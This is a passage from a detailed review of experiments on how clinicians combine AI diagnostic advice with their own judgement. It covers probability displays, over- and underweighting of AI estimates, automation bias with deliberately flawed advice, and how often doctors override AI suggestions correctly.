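The experiment closest to testing a full list with probabilities is Tschandl and colleagues' 2020 study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, in which clinicians sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories. According to a 2024 review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, the study tested three kinds of support: a probability for every category, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when clinicians saw a probability for every category, but did not improve with the other two displays.

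The AI was a small image classifier trained on 8,012 pictures, and it is now outdated. A newer AI wouldn't fix the larger problem, which is that the displays contained different information. The full set of probabilities shows which diagnosis the AI considers most likely, while a 90% probability of malignancy doesn't distinguish melanoma from other skin cancers. Clinicians might have improved just as much if the screen had shown only the AI's top diagnosis, without any percentages.

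In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Each piece of advice came with a randomly chosen confidence between 65% and 94%. There was no evidence that a higher percentage made the physicians more confident in their own diagnoses or changed how useful they found the advice.

The AI's stated confidence seemed to change how physicians responded to its explanations. Some physicians saw a box drawn around the abnormality, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. When the AI's advice was right, physicians were more accurate overall with the box (92.8%) than with the example (85.3%). The box had this advantage for non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was 80% or more, and for radiologists only when it was lower.

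Even here, the researchers varied more than the percentage. To make the simulation realistic, they also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples when the confidence was high. They assigned the confidence at random, so 90% was as likely to accompany wrong advice as right advice, and a physician would have gained nothing by learning to trust high percentages more. The study can therefore show whether a high percentage is persuasive, but not whether an accurate one is useful.

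The Seoul study used the models' own confidence. High confidence was associated with higher odds that reader and model would work together successfully (odds ratio 3.82), and the association was weaker among experts. This association could arise even if readers ignored the confidence, because models tend to be more confident about cases they get right, and readers do better when the advice is right.

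Xu and colleagues' simplest display also included the classifier's confidence, and no group saw the prediction without it. A ranked list without numbers had no clear benefit over working without AI, and a written explanation makes readers more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it is right. Tschandl and colleagues' result for probabilities is encouraging, but it can't separate the effect of the percentages from the effect of the diagnosis they point to. None of these experiments kept the diagnoses and their order the same and varied only whether each diagnosis had a calibrated probability beside it.

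## How clinicians combine a stated probability with their own judgement

If the screen shows a calibrated probability and the doctor already has her own estimate, how far she should move towards the AI's figure depends on whether the two estimates are based on the same evidence.

### What a rational reader would do

Suppose 10% of patients like hers have a pulmonary embolism. The doctor's own findings lead her to a probability of 0.30, and the AI gives 0.50. If her evidence and the AI's are independent once the disease is known, she should combine them like this:

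combined log-odds = doctor's log-odds + AI's log-odds − prior log-odds

In base-2 logarithms, her odds of 3 to 7 are −1.22, the AI's even odds are 0, and the prior odds of 1 to 9 are −3.17. She adds the first two and subtracts the prior once, because both estimates already include it. The result is −1.22 + 0 + 3.17 = 1.95, which is odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.79.

The combined probability is higher than both estimates because each set of findings alone raises the probability above the prior of 0.10. If the AI had given 0.10, its evidence would have been neutral and the doctor should have stayed at 0.30. Averaging the two figures would have wrongly lowered her estimate to 0.20.

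If the doctor and the AI used the same findings, their estimates of 0.30 and 0.50 differ only because they interpret those findings differently. She should settle between the two, closer to the estimate of whichever is usually more accurate. She has no reason to go above 0.50, and adding the log-odds of the two estimates would count every finding twice.

The doctor's estimate and the AI's often draw on evidence that only partly overlaps. Suppose both account for the patient's swollen leg, but only the doctor knows about a recent operation, which doubles the odds of embolism. If she trusts how the AI weighted the leg, she should double the AI's odds to account for the operation and not adjust for the leg again. An AI probability of 0.5, or even odds, would then become odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.67.

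A clinician therefore needs to know what the number already includes. If a program lists the findings it used, she can check whether the operation is there and enter it if not. A language model given the whole record may not provide such a list. Its answer may also reflect her own opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it was shown them first, compared with 3% when it answered independently.

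The combined probability also depends on the AI's prior. If its prior probability of embolism is 20%, its 0.50 represents a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 9. Combining that with the doctor's independent evidence gives 0.63 instead of 0.79.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how 227 professional radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In two of the experiment's three versions, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities,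 so the researchers could see how the probabilities changed that radiologist's estimates.

The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave a separate probability for each abnormality. The radiologists learned that it used only the X-ray, saw how accurate it had been in earlier tests, and looked at 50 examples of its output. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. Their main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

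The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 0.88. The radiologists moved their probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

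The average effect was flat because improvements in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved the radiologists' estimates when it gave a probability near zero and worsened them when it gave a mid-range one. Estimates also improved among radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened among those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

#### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

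Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

A rational reader would give both a weight of 1, after adjusting the AI's likelihood ratio for any overlap in evidence. With the estimated weights, the doctor who started at 0.30 and saw the AI's 0.50 would end at 0.46. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should have reached 0.79.

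Readers' estimates get worse when they treat the AI's probability as independent of their own judgement, although both are based on the same image. Giving the AI too little weight can't make estimates worse by itself, because the reader still moves in the right direction.

Suppose the prior is again 10%. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and gives a probability of 0.50, and the AI gives 0.30. Because 0.30 is above the prior, it looks like further evidence of disease, and treating it as independent would raise her estimate to 0.79. But if the AI's figure reflects the same shadow, it is a lower estimate from evidence she has already counted, and she has no reason to raise hers. With the estimated weights, she would still raise it, to 0.59, so the low weight on the AI makes her error smaller but doesn't remove it.

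The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing it raised their average estimate, although using both sources correctly would have lowered it. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and in these the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the same mistake would have moved the estimate in the right direction and not too far, and the AI reduced the average error by 0.095.

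These results depend on the correct update, which the researchers had to estimate with a machine-learning model. The weight on the AI ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 across the three versions they fitted, so the amount of underweighting is uncertain. But in all three, the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. The version that assumed the radiologists ignored the overlap fitted their answers best.

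Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that the best possible use of advice works better than leaving the decision to a more accurate adviser. The two findings are compatible because ideally combining the radiologist's judgement with the AI's output was also the most accurate option for the X-rays, but the radiologists did not achieve this.

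### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and 324 patients to find what distinguished those who gained more. Martin converted each probability into a yes or no and compared it with the expert panel's answer for 15 abnormalities. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it.

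Martin related each radiologist's gain from the AI to their accuracy and calibration without it. Martin measured calibration as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a radiologist who is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 95% has a gap of five points. A radiologist who happens to misread one X-ray without the AI will look both less able and more improved on that case, so Martin measured both traits on that radiologist's other patients.

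Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate than others with similar calibration gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI. Those who were one standard deviation better calibrated than others with similar accuracy gained 0.49 points more. Less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, and well-calibrated ones may know better when to rely on the AI.

Calibration alone had almost no association with the gain. The more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the associations of accuracy and calibration with the gain cancelled out when Martin analysed either one alone.

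*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, suggests a mechanism. If more confident people give more weight to their own first assessment, those whose confidence is unjustified will underuse good advice. Martin's data give this only weak support. The main measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. With a measure that distinguished them, more overconfident radiologists gained less from the AI, but the association was not significant, nor was it significant with expected calibration error. These are also only associations, of about half a percentage point, so they don't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use an AI.

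### Medical students who gave the advice too much weight

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found instead that medical students gave AI advice too much weight. In their experiment, 257 Chinese medical students each worked through 15 written cases. The researchers call the students' decisions diagnostic, but the task was to choose the right drug from five. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right on about 73% of the questions, while students working without help had been right on 61.7% of similar ones.

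The researchers calculated how accurate the AI would have to be for a rational reader to change her answer as much as each student did. Suppose a student gives drug B 30%, the AI recommends B, and she raises it to 85%. Her odds have risen from 0.43 to 5.7, a factor of about 13. The calculation assumes that a wrong AI is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. An AI with 77% accuracy would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.77 ÷ (0.23 ÷ 4), or about 13, so the student has treated it as 77% accurate. (Khanna and colleagues give about 85% for this example, but their own formula gives 77%.)

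When advice came with an explanation, students treated it as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations accounted for only part of the students' trust. The format also mattered. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%.

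| Advice shown | Implied accuracy when the AI was right | Implied accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 90.2% | 80.0% |
| One drug, with explanation | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 77.7% | 71.7% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 81.9% | 79.7% |

The 88.2% isn't necessarily a mistake, because a student who could tell good advice from bad would follow right advice more closely than 73% accuracy justifies, and wrong advice less closely. The 79.2% is better evidence of overweighting, because it should have been below 73%. Any student who put all 100 points on the recommended drug also counts as treating the AI as infallible, which raises the averages.

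Students who saw probabilities without an explanation came closest to the AI's true accuracy. That format also named a second drug, which made an alternative easier to consider, so the probabilities may not be the cause.

Explanations raised the average probability that students assigned to the right drug by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities assigned the right drug a higher probability than students who saw a single recommendation, both with an explanation (11.6% compared with 7.3%) and without one (18.2% compared with 10.4%). Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities makes the harm from explanations worse, because explanations of wrong advice lowered the figure by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. But the drop was larger with probabilities because those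 students started from a higher figure.

### Doctors who followed wrong labels

Two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) seem to contradict the radiologists' underweighting even more strongly. The first included 105 doctors and the second 118, all recruited online. DHInsights reported on the study in August 2026 in *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*.

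Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels presented as an AI's marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive", but were unrelated to how patients responded. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

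| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels clearly influenced the doctors, but believing them may not have been irrational. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the margin of error for the difference in recovery rates is about 28 percentage points either way. A doctor who initially trusted the labels therefore did not see enough evidence to rule out a difference as large as the one in the ratings. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about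 the disease.

The ratings in the second experiment are more clearly wrong, but the error may not be about AI. The doctors rated the drug at 69.5 and 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. They may have reported that recovery rate without comparing it with the rate in untreated patients. DHInsights' article wrongly states that the doctors saw evidence that their patients had not healed. Most patients did recover, which is why the useless drug looked effective.

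No group of doctors saw the same labels from another source, either. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier study of members of the public, found the same errors with labels that were not attributed to an AI. In the first experiment with doctors, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. The experiments show that doctors can be slow to abandon a wrong classification, but not that they trust an AI more than another source.

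### Why the results differ

| | Radiologists | Medical students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | A probability for each abnormality | One drug, or two with probabilities | A label for each patient |
| Own evidence | The X-ray, sometimes with clinical history | Their knowledge of the drugs | Recoveries they observed |
| Use of the AI | Too little weight | Too much weight in most formats | Kept following wrong labels |

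Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different tasks. The radiologists had to combine two estimates for one patient, while the doctors had to learn from a series of 60 patients whether a classification was useful. The same person could give an AI too little weight on a familiar X-ray and still be slow to notice that its labels are worthless. The radiologists could also judge each X-ray themselves, even when the AI's figure was on the screen from the start. The doctors had no prior knowledge of the disease or the drug, so at first they had only the label to guide them.

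Expertise probably matters mainly when it applies to the case at hand. The doctors' medical training did not stop them from making errors about an invented disease. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI's recommendation. When it differed from their own diagnosis, professors of ear medicine accepted it in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. The professors rejected the AI's recommendation most often, but only 11 of the 26 diagnoses they made after doing so were right.

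The evidence that the advice's format matters is better, because Khanna and colleagues assigned the formats at random. Students gave a single recommendation much more weight than two options with probabilities, even though the same AI had produced both. Unlike a bare label, a probability indicates how strong the advice is supposed to be. Information about the AI's errors may have a similar effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 university students who classified fictitious tissue samples, found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output, whereas Vinas and colleagues told their doctors nothing about how accurate the labels were.

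The format can't be the only cause, though. Even when shown probabilities without an explanation, the students gave the AI roughly the weight its accuracy justified, while the radiologists gave it about a quarter to a half of that weight. Showing radiologists the same AI output on the same X-rays, as either a label or a probability, would separate the effect of format from those of task and expertise. Telling some of them which image features the probability already reflected would also test whether they could stop double-counting evidence.

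## Whether clinicians notice when the list is wrong

Clinicians make commission errors, where they accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI, and omission errors, where they reject a correct one. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), however, in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, use "omission error" for overlooking a problem that the AI also missed. A list that leaves out the right diagnosis can lead to this mistake, which is probably the hardest to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

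### Lists that leave out the right diagnosis

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, counted both kinds of error among physicians at a Japanese university hospital. An AI had taken the histories of real patients, written them up and listed ten possible diagnoses for each. Twenty-two physicians read 16 of these histories and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's lists. The researchers chose the cases so that exactly eight of the 16 lists included the right diagnosis.

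| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with the list helping when it was right and hurting when it was wrong, but 11 physicians per group are too few to confirm this.

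Physicians who saw a list that included the right diagnosis still left it out of their answers in 14 of 88 cases, an omission error rate of 15.9%. Physicians without the list missed 27.3% of the same diagnoses. The list therefore seems to have prevented some misses, even though the remaining ones count in the study as errors in using it.

Harada and colleagues found a commission error rate of 14.8% (26 of 176 cases). They counted a commission error only when every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list. The list was right in 88 of the 176 cases. If all 26 errors came from the 88 cases with a wrong list, the rate for those cases would be 29.5%. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 61 of the cases with a wrong list, but at least 35 of those answers don't count as commission errors because they included a wrong diagnosis that wasn't on the list.

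#### How many of the AI's diagnoses the physicians wrote down

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up analysis of the same experiment, measured the share of physicians' diagnoses that also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70.2% among physicians who saw the list and 55.1% among those who did not. The list changed the physicians' third diagnosis more than their first, with the two groups differing by about 19 percentage points on the third and about 10 on the first.

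Physicians in the study by Harada and colleagues showed no sign of discounting the AI's list when it was wrong. Seeing the list raised the share of diagnoses that matched it by 13 points when the list was right (from 70.9% to 84.1%) and by 16 points when it was wrong (from 39.9% to 56.1%). Harada and colleagues suggest that physicians could partly tell right lists from wrong ones, because those who saw the lists matched the wrong ones less often, but the same was true of physicians who never saw them.

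The list had the largest effect on interns, whose matches were 79.3% with it and 52.5% without it. For attending physicians, who had finished their training, the figures were 63.7% and 56.4%, and the difference was not significant. Interns also made more commission errors (25.0% compared with 9.4%). Most interns said they checked the AI's list soon after reading the case, while most of the other physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses first. Checking the list earlier may explain some of the difference between the groups, though only three interns saw the lists.

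#### Asking physicians whether the list is right

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), 20 physicians read 20 cases, each with a list of ten diagnoses from the same kind of system. Half of the lists included the final diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

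| | They said it was on the list | They said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 64 | 36 |

Clinicians correctly judged whether a list was right or wrong 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They noticed only about a third of the wrong lists. Rare diseases don't fully explain why they missed the rest, since the diagnoses missing from the lists included typical cases of heart failure, shingles and kidney infection.

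Answering the question didn't improve the physicians' diagnoses either. Those who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for those who did not, a difference that was not significant. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the physicians had nothing to help them judge whether they were trusting the AI too much.

Physicians who judged the list correctly got the diagnosis right more often (54.5% compared with 20.8%), and Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better judgements of the list could lead to better diagnoses. But knowing the diagnosis could just as easily be what helps physicians judge the list. A physician who recognises heart failure can see that it isn't on the list, while one who doesn't recognise it has little reason to think that anything is missing. Most of the correct judgements (87 of 123) were also about lists that already gave the physician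 the correct diagnosis.

If noticing a wrong list mostly depends on already knowing the diagnosis, telling clinicians to be more sceptical will not help much. A calibrated probability for "none of these" would give them a clue that doesn't depend on their knowledge.

### Deliberate errors

Experimenters can also plant errors in the AI's advice. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

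Clinicians first judged two patients without AI and were 73% accurate. They then judged six patients with an AI's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of each chest X-ray. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
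| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models, even though they showed the problem. When a model had based its pneumonia rating on age, the heat map highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

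Most of the lost accuracy came from commission errors, in which clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Many clinicians may not have known what to look for. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. A heat map also shows only which parts of the image the model used, so the clinician has to infer from a highlighted collarbone that the model is estimating age.

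A biased model reduced clinicians' performance much more than a standard one improved it. Without heat maps, the losses would cancel the gains if about one prediction in five came from a biased model (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With heat maps, the share would be about one in three. Both estimates assume that clinicians would respond the same way if the bias were less frequent.

#### Errors in a chatbot's advice

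*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians from Pakistan who knew that AI could be wrong. They had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

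*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a scoring rubric that gives points for the final diagnosis, three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

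These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the three cases that had them. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not prevent the harm.

### Wrong information or automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Doctors also make worse diagnoses when they receive a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would attribute that to excessive trust in machines.

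The trial's design can't answer these questions. The registration treats a larger gap between the two groups' scores as evidence of stronger automation bias, but the scores don't measure how carefully physicians checked the advice. Even a careful physician can be misled, especially by a source that is usually right. The trial also had no comparison group that received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague.

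The study also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from sound advice helping one group rather than flawed advice harming the other. If the physicians would have scored 80% without AI, sound advice raised scores by 4.9 points and flawed advice lowered them by 6.7. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed set of recommendations did no net harm. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point because it first measured clinicians' accuracy without AI.

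A better test of the objection gives people the same advice with different labels. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and other physicians made diagnoses from X-rays, with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

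The label did matter in a later experiment with the same materials. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. All of the advice was correct, so they may have been more accurate because they were more willing to follow an AI. The experiment didn't test whether they would also have followed incorrect AI advice more often.

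Physicians may find wrong suggestions hard to reject, regardless of who makes them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. A physician only has to see that a correct suggestion fits the findings to accept it, but she usually has to think of a diagnosis that fits better before she can reject a wrong one.

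The objection therefore seems right about what Qazi and colleagues' trial can prove, but it doesn't make their result less worrying. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed the same error from a colleague. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them about AI errors should help. If they can't tell that a particular piece of information is wrong, they need independent evidence about that case.

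### Warnings and prompts

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave physicians evidence of that kind. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

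The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Every physician in that group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The rating seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and could not point to a particular error. The higher score could mean that physicians rejected more of the flawed recommendations or that they followed more of the sound ones.

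The rating applied to a whole recommendation, not to each diagnosis in it. A physician who sees a red light knows to be careful but can't tell from it whether the problem is the leading diagnosis, a missing alternative or a misread blood test. A ranked list gives each diagnosis its own probability, such as 75% for appendicitis, and the trial doesn't show whether those probabilities would work as well as the rating.

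The rating also comes from AI, so it can be wrong. Three other models may detect a planted error easily because ChatGPT did not make it itself. They are probably worse at detecting ChatGPT's natural mistakes, since models trained on similar text may all rate the same wrong diagnosis as likely. A green light on such a mistake would make a commission error more likely.

#### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

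Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what physicians read about responsibility instead of adding information about the AI's accuracy. They recruited 105 Chinese physicians and analysed results from the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each of four groups. For each of ten cases adapted from medical licensing questions, the physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw advice from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

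One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, the software raised the physician's responsibility when she and the AI disagreed. The control group had none of these arrangements.

| Group | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
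| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than the control group, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. In the equal-responsibility group, confidence matched accuracy significantly less well. Accuracy was also lower, but that difference fell just short of significance. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no significant difference, so hospitals shouldn't expect a statement that the doctor makes the final decision to improve diagnoses.

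The equal and dynamic groups started with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about as often, so the difference probably came from which changes they made. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

A 12.5-point improvement from a prompt is large, and it comes from comparing two groups of 24 people. Liu and Wu specified their outcomes in a public plan before collecting data, but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. They warn that the effect may fade if physicians see the prompts every day and stop reading them.

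### Who overrides the AI, and when they are right

In an experiment reported in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 photographs of the retina, covering 21 conditions. For each photograph, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's five leading diseases, five possible abnormalities and a heat map before deciding whether to change their answer.

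Trainees changed their diagnosis 75.4% of the time when it conflicted with the AI's first choice, and experts 42.6%. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2% overall, and from 51.5% to 75.5% among trainees. All experience groups ended with accuracy between 72% and 76%. The experts were more reluctant to change their diagnoses, but they did not end up more accurate than the trainees.

Of the diagnoses that doctors changed, 70.4% went from wrong to right, 6.3% went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong diagnosis to another. The 14.8-point rise in accuracy must equal the corrections minus the harmful changes, so the doctors changed about 23% of their diagnoses (14.8 ÷ (0.704 − 0.063) = 23.1). The estimates below combine this figure with Guo and colleagues' breakdown of the diagnoses that doctors kept.

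| First diagnosis | What happened next | Per 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Doctor kept it and the AI agreed | 54.2 |
| Right | Doctor kept it against a wrong suggestion | 2.7 |
| Right | Doctor changed it to a wrong one | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Doctor changed it to the right one | 16.3 |
| Wrong | Doctor changed it to another wrong one | 5.4 |
| Wrong | Doctor kept it although the AI could have corrected it | 15.0 |
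| Wrong | Doctor kept it and the AI did not help | 5.0 |

In about four of every 100 readings, the AI's suggestions put a correct diagnosis at risk, and the doctors kept that diagnosis roughly two-thirds of the time. In about 31 of every 100, the doctors had a chance to correct an error but did so only about half the time. They missed a correction ten times as often as they gave up a correct diagnosis. Counting only the times the AI misled a doctor would therefore have missed most of the avoidable errors in these readings.

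In this experiment, following the AI was usually the better choice when it and a doctor disagreed, but that doesn't mean doctors should generally override less. In the Japanese experiment, half the lists lacked the right diagnosis, and the attending physicians' reluctance to follow them probably prevented some commission errors. Because such reluctance can help or harm depending on the system, a doctor needs to know how accurate the AI is for the kind of case in front of her.

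A more radical argument is that doctors should not override some systems at all. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together. The eye doctors' results are compatible with this. The AI alone would have scored roughly 85%, compared with 73.2% for the doctors using it, if its first choice was right whenever it agreed with a correct doctor or a doctor could have used it to correct an error. The 85% estimate is probably too high, because some of the corrections may have come from diagnoses lower on the AI's list or from the doctor's own second look.

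#### When the answer key is uncertain

Baltay and colleagues show how much counts like these can depend on the choice of answer key. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students, rather than clinicians, look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI. They chose the images so that the AI agreed with the labels in a public database for 35 of them. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images independently and considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call either way.

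| | Database labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Agreed with a wrong AI | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Rejected a right AI | 19.1% | 11.4% |

The improvement with AI was significant when decisions were scored against the database labels but not, in the main analysis, against the panel's grades. Using the panel's grades also halved the rate at which students were counted as accepting wrong advice, although their decisions were the same. Just over half of that drop came from leaving out the uncertain images, and the rest from grading the remaining ones differently. The panel saw osteoarthritis in five images that were labelled healthy in the database. Regrading these five changed 101 decisions in which a student had agreed with the AI from wrong to right, and 51 from right to wrong.

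The software also showed the students a confidence figure that was easy to misread. The figure was 0% when the AI gave osteoarthritis a probability of 50%, and 50% when the probability was 75% or 25%. A student who saw 0% might reasonably have thought that the AI was certain to be wrong. Baltay and colleagues did not test how the students interpreted the figure.

The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the database labels. Before discussing the images, its three members often gave different grades, and on average they graded the disease as more severe than the database did. For borderline images like these, researchers can measure how often a person departs from the AI's advice, but they can't reliably measure how often that person is right to do so.

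## Trials of effects on diagnosis and patient outcomes

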